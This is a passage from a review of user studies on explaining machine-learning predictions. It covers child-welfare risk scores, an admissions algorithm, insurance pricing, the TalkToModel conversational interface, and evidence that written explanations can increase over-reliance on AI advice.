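The favourite display also confused people. It originally listed all of the model's inputs, many with almost no effect on the score, and its wording suited developers better than social workers. The researchers shortened the default list to ten inputs and rewrote the entries.

Much of the awkward wording came from *one-hot encoding*, which turns a category into a set of yes-or-no columns so that a regression can use it. The model had one column for the child's age in years and others for age groups. For a two-year-old, the display might have contained these rows, with invented contributions:

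| Model's feature | Value | Contribution to risk |
|---|---|---|
| Age of child | 2 | −0.05 |
| Child is less than 1 year old | FALSE | −0.20 |
| Child is between the ages of 1 and 3 | TRUE | +0.40 |
| Child is 4 or older | FALSE | +0.05 |

A screener who reads these rows separately might conclude that being two years old both raises and lowers the risk. The revised display combines such rows into one and adds their contributions, which total +0.20 here. SHAP scores can be added this way because they are parts of a total. The researchers also replaced "child has siblings: FALSE" with "child does not have siblings" after a participant complained that "true" and "false" were hard to interpret.

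A developer may still need the original four rows, because they would show if a programming error had put the two-year-old in two age groups at once. In the combined row, the same error would appear only as a slightly odd total.

In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) draw general lessons from this project and four others, in fields such as healthcare and cybersecurity. They distinguish readable features from features worded as the users would word them. "Gender is male: TRUE" is readable, but "gender: male" takes less effort to read. They also recommend using categories that are meaningful in the field, such as infant, toddler and teenager, and replacing closely related counts with a total, such as one figure for all past abuse referrals.

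Better wording cannot explain why a factor matters. One screener saw that two parents' missing dates of birth had lowered a risk score and could not see how that would protect a child. Perhaps the agency's records are less complete for families it has seldom dealt with, and those families are less likely to have a child removed from home. If so, the model has learned a pattern in the agency's records rather than something that protects children.

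The new vocabulary may even have made this misunderstanding more likely. The researchers avoided "positive" and "negative" contributions, because a positive number is bad news in this setting, and used the screeners' own terms, "risk factor" and "protective factor". But Sibyl calls any input that lowered the score a protective factor, while screeners use the term for something like a mother who keeps a violent partner away from her children.

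### Changing a family's history on screen

In the Sandbox, screeners could change up to four factors and see the new score. A second table listed the score that would result from reversing each yes-or-no factor on its own. In interviews, staff had asked for this kind of display because they wanted to know what could change to reduce a child's risk. The scores cannot show this, because the model learned which factors accompany removals, not what causes them.

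Food aid, which puzzled some screeners when it appeared among the factors, shows the difference. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 families receive food aid and 300 of them are in severe poverty, compared with 60 of the other 600. Authorities remove children from 10% of families in severe poverty and 2% of the rest, whether or not they receive aid. The removal rate is then 8% with food aid and 2.8% without it. If the model has no direct measure of poverty, switching food aid to "no" on the screen cuts the predicted risk by almost two thirds. Ending the aid itself would leave the families just as poor and might put their children in more danger.

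Similarly, changing the number of past referrals from six to zero shows what the model would predict for a family with a different record. It doesn't show that the referrals caused the danger, and the family can't erase them. Because the model predicts whether the authorities will remove a child, a long record might raise the score partly by making officials more willing to do so, even if the child is in no greater danger.

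When the screeners saw the draft, they worried that people would read the Sandbox as suggesting actions or describing real causes, and thought it better suited to supervisors reviewing past decisions. Zytek and colleagues report that displays of this kind made participants more likely to read causes into the model, though they did not measure how often this happened. One participant was also unsure whether related factors would change together. In the original version they did not, as in the What-If Tool, so a user could change a child's age from 2 to 14 while the child stayed in the group aged 1 to 3.

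### Pyreal and Explingo

The group later built Pyreal, which automates the rewording (Zytek, Wang and colleagues, 2023). A developer specifies once how to translate the model's features into terms that users understand, and Pyreal then applies the translation to each explanation, for instance by replacing latitude and longitude with the name of a neighbourhood. The group used it for child-welfare screening and for monitoring wind turbines.

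They tested it with 94 people, who rated SHAP charts for a model of house prices and a model of students' grades. Each person saw translated charts for one model and untranslated charts for the other. The table gives average ratings of usefulness on a scale of 1 to 5. For people who had worked in real estate, it includes only ratings of the house-price charts.

| Participants | Translated charts | Untranslated charts |
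|---|---|---|
| Little experience with data, no work in real estate | 3.06 | 2.40 |
| More experience with data, no work in real estate | 2.73 | 3.01 |
| Had worked in real estate | 2.88 | 2.72 |

The translation helped the people it was designed for, though even they gave the charts only a middling rating. People with more data experience rated the untranslated charts higher, which fits the idea that developers and domain experts need different wording. But when 20 other people saw both versions side by side, they usually preferred the translated chart, whether they had more data experience (61 of 80 comparisons) or less (110 of 120).

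The comments are better evidence that translation helps people check a model. Participants with little data experience questioned the model's logic in seven comments on translated charts, for example by objecting that income affected house prices too strongly. They did so in only one comment on an untranslated chart. Many of the other complaints about untranslated charts were about the values themselves, such as a block of houses with "−0.58 bedrooms", which came from rescaling the data.

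*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to turn SHAP explanations into short written accounts and to grade them for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness. The accounts scored well, particularly when the language model was given a few good examples, but grading them was harder in complex fields.

### Evidence from working agencies

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a risk model to support screening in 2016. By May 2024, several other US counties, including Larimer, were also using such models (Allegheny County, 2024). A planned trial in Colorado could have shown whether explanations improve screening decisions. The plan, published in the AEA RCT Registry (2020), divided families into four groups. Staff would see a score with an explanation for one group, a score alone for the second, an explanation alone for the third, and neither for the fourth.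 The explanations were to include factor contributions and a sandbox, as in Sibyl. According to a September 2022 note, the researchers dropped both groups with explanations because the partner organisation did not consider them feasible.

Grimon and Mills report the results of the reduced trial, which ran for 17 months from November 2020 and covered 4,681 children in an unnamed Colorado county. Teams could see the children's scores for a random selection of households, and they recorded the scores in at least 73% of those cases. Children in these households later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. A difference of this size could be due to chance (*p* = 0.068), but a combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment also fell (*p* = 0.046).

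The staff investigated about as many families as before, and no more of those with high scores, so they were not simply following the score. But their investigations were more likely to reach children who were being harmed. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score drew attention to facts it did not include, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances. Before the trial, staff had been trained on what the score predicted and which information it used. This addressed one of the four problems in the Sibyl study without any new display.

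The trial is also relevant to the staff's ethical concerns. When teams couldn't see the score, they investigated Black children with below-median scores far more often than other children with similar scores, but the rates were similar when teams could see it. The sample included only 170 Black children, so the size of this change is very uncertain.

These results show that a score can help without an explanation, but not whether an explanation would help more. A list of factors could save a team time looking up a family's history. But it could also keep the discussion on that history, even though the benefit seems to have come from looking beyond it.

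A larger study, Haim and Vaithianathan's *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (2026), found weaker effects. It examined a county in the western United States that introduced a score without an explanation in December 2021. For technical reasons, only teams that met in the morning could see the score, so the researchers compared them with afternoon teams, using about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023. Vaithianathan also worked on Sibyl and led the development of the score used in the Colorado trial.

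Teams investigated fewer low-risk referrals when the score was available, and assigned more cases to a less intrusive type of assessment. The effects were small, and the change in the overall investigation rate was mostly not statistically significant. The comparison is also weaker than a randomised trial, because morning and afternoon teams handled somewhat different cases and the county lacked precise records of which earlier meetings took place in the morning. The effects appeared mostly in the first months and then faded, and Sibyl's test was too short to detect such a pattern.

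## Explaining an admissions algorithm to the public: a controlled experiment

Sibyl explained a risk score to the staff who used it. The people being scored are usually lay users, who instead need to understand the score to judge whether they have been treated fairly. *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested four ways of explaining a university admissions algorithm to the public. Unlike the evaluations of RuleMatrix, SuRE and Sibyl, this experiment randomly assigned people to displays and included a group that got almost no explanation.

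### Five versions of one algorithm

The algorithm decides on applications to a master's programme. To train it, Cheng and colleagues invented 100 applicants whose details matched a public university's published statistics. Two of the researchers, who knew the university's admissions process, sorted the applicants into strong reject, weak reject, weak accept and strong accept. A linear model then learned to reproduce these decisions from 15 attributes. It multiplies each attribute *x*ⱼ by a weight *w*ⱼ and adds up the results:

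$$s(x)=w_0+\sum_{j=1}^{15}w_jx_j$$

Three cut-off points divide the total into the four decisions.

Each explanation was built around a card with one applicant's attributes and the algorithm's decision. The versions differed in whether they showed the calculation ("white-box") or hid it ("black-box"), and in whether people could change the attributes:

| Version | What people saw | What they could do |
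|---|---|---|
| White-box interactive | Card, decision and a bar showing the calculation | Change attributes and watch the bar and decision |
| White-box static | Card, decision and a bar showing the calculation | Scroll through a fixed set of applicants |
| Black-box interactive | Card and decision | Change attributes and watch the decision |
| Black-box static | Card and decision | Scroll through 20 applicants, five for each decision |
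| Control | A list of the attributes | Read the list |

Each attribute had its own colour in the bar, and labels marked the boundaries between decisions. Suppose an applicant has 44 points and needs 50 for a weak accept, and a better maths score would add four. In the white-box interactive version, the bar grows to 48 when the user raises the maths score, so the user sees that maths counts and that the applicant is still two points short. In the black-box interactive version, the decision stays "weak reject", so the user can't tell whether maths counts. Someone with a static version has to compare applicants who may differ in ten attributes at once.

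The bar shows the true calculation only because the model is linear. A university that used a forest of 200 decision trees could still let people change attributes, but its bars would have to come from a method such as SHAP, whose output Kaur and colleagues found people can misread.

### Measured and self-reported understanding

Cheng and colleagues recruited 202 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, in August 2018. They kept the 199 who passed an attention check, about 40 for each version. About 70% said they knew little or nothing about algorithms. Everyone earned two dollars, plus up to three more for correct answers.

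The test had 12 questions. Four asked which of several changes would help an applicant most, such as raising the verbal or the maths score from 150 to 165. Five asked people to predict the algorithm's decision or pick the applicant with the best chance. For the other three, the researchers hid the names of three attributes, because most people would guess that better grades help even if they had learned nothing from the display. These questions asked, for example, whether raising "Unnamed Attribute 1" from 40 to 70 would help, hurt or make no difference.

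For self-reported understanding, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I understand the admission algorithm" from 1 to 7. They also answered questions about trust on a scale of the same length. The averages below come from adding each group's reported difference to the control group's result:

| Version | Correct answers (of 12) | Self-rated understanding | Minutes | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
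| Control | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Black-box static | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| White-box static | 6.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 4.7 |
| Black-box interactive | 6.9 | 5.3 | 10.0 | 4.7 |
| White-box interactive | 7.5 | 5.4 | 11.9 | 4.5 |

Three of the four explanations raised test scores significantly. The article's text says that all four did, but its figures show that the gain from the black-box static version could easily be due to chance. Even the best group got more than a third of the questions wrong.

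Cheng and colleagues report that interaction raised scores by about two correct answers (2.06) and showing the calculation raised them by about one (1.09). Both figures probably overstate the differences between the explanations, because the baseline seems to include the control group. Comparing averages across only the four explanation groups gives differences of about 1.6 and 0.7. Interaction still clearly helps, but the benefit of showing the calculation is less certain.

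The two interactive groups also spent more than twice as long as the control group, and all four explanation groups gained between 0.4 and 0.5 correct answers per extra minute. Interaction may therefore have helped mainly by keeping people at the task. It may also have helped for a simpler reason. Participants appear to have had the interface available during the test, so those with an interactive version could enter an applicant from a question and read off the decision without understanding the algorithm.

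Self-ratings did not follow the scores closely. The control group, which saw only a list of attributes, got 39% of the answers right, yet its average self-rating was above the midpoint of the scale. Only the interactive versions raised self-ratings significantly. The researchers suggest that the bar made people more aware of the algorithm's complexity and so less sure of what they had learned. People with more technical experience rated their understanding higher but did not score higher. People with a bachelor's degree scored about one question higher than those without. The explanations did not work significantly better for either group, although groups of 40 are too small to rule out a difference.

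### Why trust stayed the same

None of the explanations changed trust significantly, but the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. For the two versions with the highest trust, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of 0.3 points to a rise of 0.8.

Participants' comments suggest why learning about the calculation might not change their trust. Some had objections that a clearer chart would not remove. One thought an algorithm could not recognise exceptional circumstances. Another wanted an interview to make their case to an admissions officer in person. A third considered the algorithm reliable but was still uneasy about a machine making the final decision.

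The hidden attributes in the test may have reduced trust. One participant complained that "the mystery variables have a lot of weight". Cheng and colleagues argue that these attributes could not have affected the comparison because every group had them. But people with a bar or adjustable values could find out how much the hidden attributes mattered, while people with only a list could not. The better explanations may therefore have given people an extra reason for distrust, which could have cancelled out some gain in trust.

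Understanding an algorithm should raise people's trust in it only if what they learn is reassuring. This algorithm copied two researchers' opinions of 100 invented applicants, and nobody had checked whether the people it favoured would do well on the course, so someone who understood this would have no particular reason to trust it more. It would have been more worrying if a display had raised trust in the algorithm, as the misleading rules did for the law students who approved a biased bail model.

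An unchanged average can also hide changes in both directions. Suppose 20 people trust the algorithm one point more after seeing that it gives weight to research experience, and another 20 trust it one point less because it ignores financial hardship. The average stays the same, although all 40 have used the explanation to form a judgement. Cheng and colleagues tested only one algorithm, so they could not find out whether explanations lead to better judgements. That would require comparing a sound algorithm with a faulty one, as Adebayo and colleagues did with dog classifiers.

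### Adding context to an insurance price

Interaction did not improve understanding in a later experiment with lay users. *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations* (Bove, Aigrain and colleagues, 2022) used a model that sets the price of car insurance by multiplying a driver's expected number of claims by the expected cost of a claim. Participants advised a fictional 43-year-old customer who wanted to insure a car that she and her 21-year-old daughter drove.

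The basic display had a card for each feature showing its SHAP contribution to the price, in red if it raised the price and green if it lowered it. The researchers tested two additions, context and exploration. The context included an introduction to how the system set prices and how to read the cards, a note from an insurance specialist on why each feature matters, and a card stating that the model did not use gender. For exploration, people could sort the cards, for instance to put the features a customer could change before the others, and open a page of prices for other feature values. In one example, a price of 187 euros would fall to 144 with a Citroën Saxo and rise to 237 with a Mercedes.

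Eighty people, 20 per version, marked each of 22 statements about the explanations as "true", "false" or "don't know". They also rated their satisfaction from 1 to 6.

| Version | Correct answers (of 22) | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Basic cards | 14.4 | 3.7 |
| With exploration | 14.3 | 4.3 |
| With context | 15.9 | 4.6 |
| With both | 15.1 | 4.8 |

Context and exploration both made people significantly more satisfied. Context raised scores by about 1.2 questions on average, which narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.06). Exploration had no significant effect on scores, but a company that measured only satisfaction would have concluded that it improved the explanations.

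Bove and colleagues see their results as the opposite of Cheng's, in which interaction improved understanding but not satisfaction. They suggest that people expect little openness from insurers and so are pleased by any sign of it. The two sets of results are partly compatible, though, because Cheng and colleagues measured trust in the algorithm and did not ask whether people liked the interface, and someone can be pleased with a clear explanation of a pricing system they distrust.

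The studies probably got different results for understanding largely because they asked different questions. Cheng and colleagues asked people to predict decisions, and changing the inputs is good practice for that. Bove and colleagues asked whether the model used a feature, whether the feature raised or lowered Marianne's price, and whether it might affect somebody else differently. People could read the first two answers from the basic cards, and an introductory sentence could supply the third. The exploration pages showed prices for other cars, but nobody had to predict one.

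Before the analysis, the researchers also removed nine of their 91 recruits because they answered the questions without using the interface. Excluding them makes sense when comparing designs, but a real insurer's website would have customers like them, and they would miss an explanation that depends on clicking.

### Confidence before and after a test

People often believe they understand how a bicycle or the tides work until they have to explain it. Psychologists call this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the same illusion in people who had studied SHAP explanations.

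Their participants acted as private lenders on a fictional website. A table showed 16 loan requests and the risk of default that a random forest predicted for each. Red cells marked values that raised the predicted risk, and blue cells marked values that lowered it. People could sort the table, load 16 other requests, or invent a request and see the prediction.

Participants explored the table for up to ten minutes, wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model worked, answered eight questions about its predictions, and then saw how they had done. After each stage, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7. A rating of 4 meant they understood the relative importance of the features, and 7 meant they also understood the effects of individual values and how features interact.

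The experiment had two groups. One was 40 people recruited through a university mailing list, whom a moderator supervised by video call. The other was 107 online workers with a university degree, who took part unsupervised and began with an extra stage in which they saw predictions without explanations.

| After this stage | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions only | – | 4.33 |
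| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering the questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Having to explain the model made the supervised group less confident, as happens when people have to explain how a bicycle works. It had no significant effect on the online group, whose ratings stayed high until they saw their results. The supervised participants spent 11 minutes on the written explanation and the online workers spent less than seven, so the online workers may not have tried hard enough to notice the gaps in their knowledge. The two groups also contained different kinds of people, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of supervision.

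Both groups had reason to be less confident. Six of the questions had five possible answers and two had three, so random guessing would give

$$6\times\tfrac{1}{5}+2\times\tfrac{1}{3}\approx1.9$$

correct answers. The supervised group averaged 2.85 and the online group 2.66. People had learned something from the table, but only about one question's worth.

The evidence that SHAP caused the illusion is weaker. The online workers already rated their understanding at 4.33 after seeing 16 predictions with no explanation. Their rating rose by 0.42 once they had the explanations, but some of that rise could have come from spending more time with the table, since no comparison group continued without SHAP. The workers may also have rated their understanding too low at the end, because it's discouraging to learn that you got five or six out of eight answers wrong.

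These results cast doubt on the self-ratings in the admissions experiment too, because Cheng and colleagues did not show people their results before asking how well they understood. They also suggest that an interface could easily be improved by asking users to predict a decision before revealing it, so that they find their mistakes while they can still explore. In Chromik's study, 85% of the supervised group and 69% of the online group agreed that the procedure had helped them assess their own understanding.

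Another remedy is to warn people about what a chart cannot show, which helped in the 2026 *Explanation Navigator* experiment. A conversational interface can give such a warning when a misunderstanding arises, but only if the user asks about it.

### The EU's right to an explanation

People in the European Union have a legal right to an explanation of some decisions made using AI. *Article 86* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from the high-risk systems listed in the Act, other than those for critical infrastructure. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, that person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The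 list includes systems that decide on admission to education, so a European university that used a model like Cheng's would probably be covered.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. The research programme AlgoSoc takes this to refer mainly to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which covers automated decisions. An applicant rejected by the algorithm alone would probably rely on the GDPR, while one rejected by a committee that consulted the algorithm's score might need Article 86.

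It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to the *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) from Austria's social affairs ministry. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, and the amendment did not change it. *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, says that obligations the amendment does not specifically address keep their original dates. On that reading, the right has existed since August 2026. But it depends on a system being high-risk, and an applicant who invokes it before December 2027 will probably face the argument that no listed system legally counts as high-risk until the postponed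 rules apply.

### Would an interactive display be enough?

The Act does not require a particular format, and a clear letter might satisfy it. An interactive display would provide part of what Article 86 requires if the university loaded it with the applicant's own record. The white-box version would show which attributes counted most and how close the applicant was to a different decision. With the black-box version, the applicant would have to work this out by trial and error. People who did that in the experiment got about five of the 12 questions wrong.

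No version shows the algorithm's role in the procedure. If a committee made the final decision, the applicant would need to know whether it could overrule the algorithm, whether it did so in practice, and what else it considered. Without this information, the display could mislead. An applicant who changes a test score on the screen and sees "weak reject" become "weak accept" might assume that the committee would have agreed.

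*Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that an explanation should enable people to recognise a breach of the law and complain about it. It cites a GDPR case in which an algorithm had judged a woman too great a credit risk for a phone contract. The EU's Court of Justice required the company to explain, in an intelligible form, the procedure and principles it had actually used to profile her. BEUC thinks the same standard should apply to Article 86, and has asked the EU to state this in guidelines.

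By that standard, an applicant could use the display to discover that the university had recorded a wrong grade, or that the algorithm gave weight to something it should have ignored. The applicant would need information about the university's practices to find out whether the training data was biased or whether anyone had supervised the system properly. In Cheng's case, the most important fact for a complaint would be that the algorithm had learned from two people's opinions of invented applicants, and none of the five versions included that fact.

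## Asking questions in words instead of using a dashboard: TalkToModel

TalkToModel lets users type questions about a model and get answers in words, so they don't have to know which chart on a dashboard to look at or how to read it. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes the system and compares it with a dashboard. TalkToModel works for classifiers that use tabular data, and it needs only their inputs and outputs.

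### From a question to an answer

Suppose a doctor has a model that predicts diabetes from eight facts about a patient. The doctor asks which three features matter most to its predictions for people over 30 with a BMI above 35. TalkToModel first translates the question into a formal query, which would look roughly like this:

`filter age greater than 30 and filter bmi greater than 35 and topk 3`

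The query language has about two dozen operations. Some select or count patients, and others compute feature attributions, search for counterfactuals, change a value to see the effect, or look for patterns in the model's errors.

T5, a language model that is small by today's standards, translates each question into a query. To train it for a new dataset, the software fills 687 question templates with the dataset's feature names and values, which produces 20,000 to 40,000 pairs of questions and queries. While T5 writes a query, the software blocks any word that would break the grammar. For numerical features, it allows only numbers from the doctor's question.

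The software then runs the query. It selects the matching patients and calculates attributions for them. Because attribution methods can disagree, it tries SHAP and four settings of LIME, and keeps the version that best identifies the features the model responds to. To test a version, it adds small amounts of random noise to the features that the version ranks highest and measures how much the prediction changes:

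$$\text{faithfulness}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|f(x)-f(x+\varepsilon_n\odot m_k)\right|$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the prediction for patient *x*, *ε*ₙ is the noise, and *m*ₖ restricts the noise to the top *k* features. *K* is 4 with eight features, and *N* is 10,000.

Suppose *K* is 2 and, using invented numbers, SHAP ranks glucose first and BMI second, while LIME ranks age first and glucose second. Adding noise to glucose alone changes the prediction by 0.040 on average, and adding it to both glucose and BMI changes it by 0.050, so SHAP scores 0.090. For LIME, the changes are 0.010 for age alone and 0.045 for age and glucose together, so it scores 0.055. TalkToModel would use SHAP for this patient because its score is higher.

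Finally, the software inserts the result into a prewritten sentence. In a published example about patients over 30, the answer listed glucose and a score for family history as the two most important features. The user can then ask about "these people", and the software looks up the last filter to identify them. In the same conversation, the model predicted diabetes for 53.2% of the patients over 30, and for 69.9% after the software added 10 to each patient's BMI.

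### Where an error can enter

The doctor could get a wrong or misleading answer at any of these steps, and only some of the errors are visible:

| Step | Possible error | What the doctor can see |
|---|---|---|
| Translating the question | The query swaps the numbers and selects people over 35 with a BMI above 30 | The answer repeats the conditions, so a careful reader can notice |
| Choosing an explanation | All five versions describe the model poorly | Nothing unusual |
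| Combining patients | Glucose matters greatly for half the group and hardly at all for the rest | One ranking for everybody |
| Reading the answer | The doctor takes "important" to mean "raises the risk" | The answer is correct but does not give the direction |

Translation errors were common in a separate test. Slack and colleagues asked online workers to reword a set of questions, then checked whether T5 produced exactly the right query. It succeeded on 76.8% of the diabetes questions, 66.4% of those about reoffending and 63.5% of those about credit. For diabetes, the figure was 84.4% when the training data contained the same combination of operations and 51.2% when it did not. The grammar check ensures that a query will run, but the query may still not match what the user asked.

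The test for choosing an explanation also has a weakness. The diabetes model consists of decision trees, so its output changes only when a value crosses a threshold. The small noise that the test adds to the input values may not be enough to cross a threshold that a realistic change in glucose would cross.

### Health workers and machine-learning professionals

Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with explainerdashboard, a popular open-source dashboard that offers similar analyses. They recruited 45 health workers, including doctors, nurses and pharmacists, and 13 machine-learning professionals. Of the health workers, 43 had no experience of machine learning beyond perhaps reading about it online. Everyone had a tutorial on both systems and answered five multiple-choice questions with each. For example, they had to work out whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient,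 or how many people the model wrongly predicted to be healthy.

| Group and system | Questions answered | Correct among those answered | Correct among all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health workers, dashboard | 74.7% | 66.1% | 49% |
| Health workers, TalkToModel | 86.2% | 91.8% | 79% |
| Professionals, dashboard | 73.8% | 62.5% | 46% |
| Professionals, TalkToModel | 93.9% | 100% | 94% |

The last column is the product of the other two. Out of five questions, health workers got about 2.5 right with the dashboard and 4.0 with TalkToModel, while professionals got 2.3 and 4.7. Both groups were significantly faster with TalkToModel. Across both groups, the median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard.

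Most participants also preferred TalkToModel, though the professionals were split on whether they would use it:

| Agreed that TalkToModel was better for | Health workers | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use | 82.2% | 84.6% |
| Confidence in their answers | 77.7% | 69.2% |
| Speed | 84.4% | 84.6% |
| Future use | 73.3% | 53.8% |

These are large gains, but the tasks suited a system that answers questions. Participants could type many of the questions into TalkToModel almost word for word, whereas with the dashboard they had to find the right page, select a patient and sort the features. Two questions about the top features for individual predictions accounted for nearly half of the mistakes with the dashboard. The study shows that people can look up facts about a model more easily by asking, but participants did not have to judge whether a prediction was right or find a fault in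 the model.

One professional wrote, "I would almost always rather look at the data myself". Slack and colleagues suggest adding charts of the raw data for such users. They also warn that TalkToModel could give people a false sense of trust by making models easier to understand.

Newer systems don't need a specially trained translator, because current language models can choose a software function and fill in its inputs. *Explainability Assistant* (2026) describes one such system for models of energy consumption. With this system, three experts answered five questions each and got all 15 right, compared with 14 of 15 (93%) with the same dashboard that Slack and colleagues used.

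### Explaining wrong advice on loans

People who use a model to make decisions need to know when to ignore it. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether a conversation helps with this. The 306 participants, recruited online, each judged ten loan applications. They decided on each one alone, then saw an AI system's advice and could change their minds. The researchers chose the applications so that the advice was right for seven and wrong for three.

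The study had five groups of about 61 people each. The first saw only the advice. The second also had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP, partial dependence plots and counterfactuals. The third got the same explanations from a chatbot with buttons and menus. The fourth used a version of this chatbot that also directed them to the features they had relied on in their first decision. The fifth could type anything to a chatbot that used GPT-4 to choose explanations and write descriptions of them.

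Two measures separate useful reliance on the AI from over-reliance. The first is how often participants switched to the AI's answer when they were initially wrong and the AI was right. The second is how often they kept their own answer when they were initially right and the AI was wrong.

| Group | Switched to right advice | Kept own right answer | Final accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
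| Advice only | 35% | 57% | 62% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% | 34 min |
| Chatbot with buttons | 60% | 23% | 67% | 52 min |
| Chatbot with buttons and guidance | 52% | 26% | 64% | 45 min |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 48% | 11% | 63% | 62 min |

All four kinds of explanation made people more likely to give up a right answer. The GPT-4 group did so in about nine cases out of ten, significantly more often than the dashboard group. Only the basic chatbot with buttons made people significantly more likely to accept good advice. The differences in final accuracy were not significant. Every group would have been more accurate, at 70%, if it had accepted all the advice.

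The results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that a conversation improved understanding and trust compared with the dashboard. Self-rated understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the chatbots with buttons. People who had the dashboard or either chatbot rated the AI as more understandable and predictable than people who saw only the advice, but the chatbots had no significant advantage over the dashboard on these ratings either.

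On an objective measure of understanding, the GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the other three groups with explanations. This measure compared the three features that people said had influenced their decisions with the features that SHAP ranked highest. The measure is imperfect because someone who understood the model but disagreed with it could get a low score.

He and colleagues suggest that the explanations created an illusion of explanatory depth, the overconfidence that Chromik and colleagues had looked for in SHAP users. In line with this, people who rated the explanations more useful were less likely to keep a correct answer when the AI was wrong. Some people also treated the GPT-4 chatbot as a second adviser, asking whether it thought an applicant was creditworthy, although its explanations came from the same model as the advice.

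The GPT-4 result is somewhat tentative because the researchers added that group later, outside their registered plan, and each participant saw only three cases of wrong advice. The experiment also doesn't show that free conversation caused more over-reliance than buttons did, since the difference between those groups was not significant. GPT-4 is now an old model. A newer one might describe an explanation's limits better, but might also be more persuasive.

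### Describing charts in words

A person who doesn't know what to ask could instead read a written description beside the chart. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested this in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* with 128 people recruited online in August 2026. The seven charts included a SHAP plot, partial dependence plots for bicycle rentals and a heatmap of a faulty circuit board. Participants saw each chart once alone and once with text by GPT-5.6 Sol. Half saw the charts alone first, and the other half saw them with the text first.

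The language model wrote the text from an image of the chart and background on the model being explained. The text covered six points, including how to read the chart, what the chart showed in this case and why that was useful. Participants then rated their understanding of the explained model and their trust in its prediction from 1 to 5.

| Rating | Chart alone | Chart and text | Estimated gain |
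|---|---|---|---|
| "I understand how the model works" | 3.61 | 3.96 | 0.35 |
| Trust in the prediction | 3.76 | 4.01 | 0.26 |

Both gains were statistically significant, and average ratings rose for all seven charts. People who seldom used explanation tools gained the most. But about a quarter of participants rated their understanding lower with the text, and a fifth rated their trust lower.

The gain in trust is less certain than the gain in understanding. People who see both versions may notice what the researchers are comparing and adjust their ratings, so Truss and colleagues also compared the two groups using only the first set of charts each group saw. The gain in understanding was still 0.35, but the gain in trust was only 0.10 and could easily be due to chance.

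The ratings do not measure whether participants understood the models better. They did not have to answer a question about a chart, predict an output or spot an error. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that their text may have created an illusion of understanding.

The time people spent on each page suggests that they may have felt better informed partly because an explanation was there. The text beside the circuit-board heatmap is about 200 words long, but half the participants spent less than 15 seconds on that page, including the time to enter their ratings. Few people can read that fast, yet this chart had the largest gain in understanding, 0.53 points. In an earlier trial with 63 people and text written by GPT-4o, participants spent nearly twice as long on pages with text, and the gains were only slightly larger.

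The text was also partly persuasive. The language model's instructions were to present the chart as a tool that supports human decisions and to mention any improvements in accuracy. The circuit board text included the result that heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That result gives readers a reason to trust such heatmaps in general but doesn't help them understand this one. Leaving out the three charts whose text included performance figures reduced the gains only slightly, though the remaining texts had the same helpful tone.

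### When the text sounds right and the model is wrong

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) shows what ratings of trust can miss. In its experiment, 85 doctors and medical students judged an AI system's findings on chest X-rays. Each person saw 80 X-rays: 20 with the AI's finding alone, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The AI was right 70% of the time.

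Written explanations led to significant over-reliance on the AI. Adding a heatmap reduced it, and the combination was the most useful of the three kinds of explanation. Three radiologists rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained. When the AI was wrong, explanations with more correct information did more harm because they persuaded people to agree with it. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and a highly rated explanation misled participants. Checking an explanation's facts is therefore not enough, because a true description of an X-ray can accompany a wrong diagnosis.

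Fluency may be only part of the problem, because text can also take more effort to check. Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found that people over-relied on AI more with written explanations than with highlighted ones, which were easier to process. A doctor can compare a heatmap with the X-ray at a glance, but has to work out which part of the image a sentence refers to.

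Answers in words are a real gain for health workers who got only half of the dashboard questions right. Someone who wants to know how many patients the model misclassifies can safely use them, provided the query is right. The risk is greater when the answer is a reason to accept a prediction. In such cases, a hospital could show the relevant chart or image beside the text and require staff to record their own judgement first. Recording a judgement is not enough on its own, because people in the loan experiment gave up right answers they had already entered.

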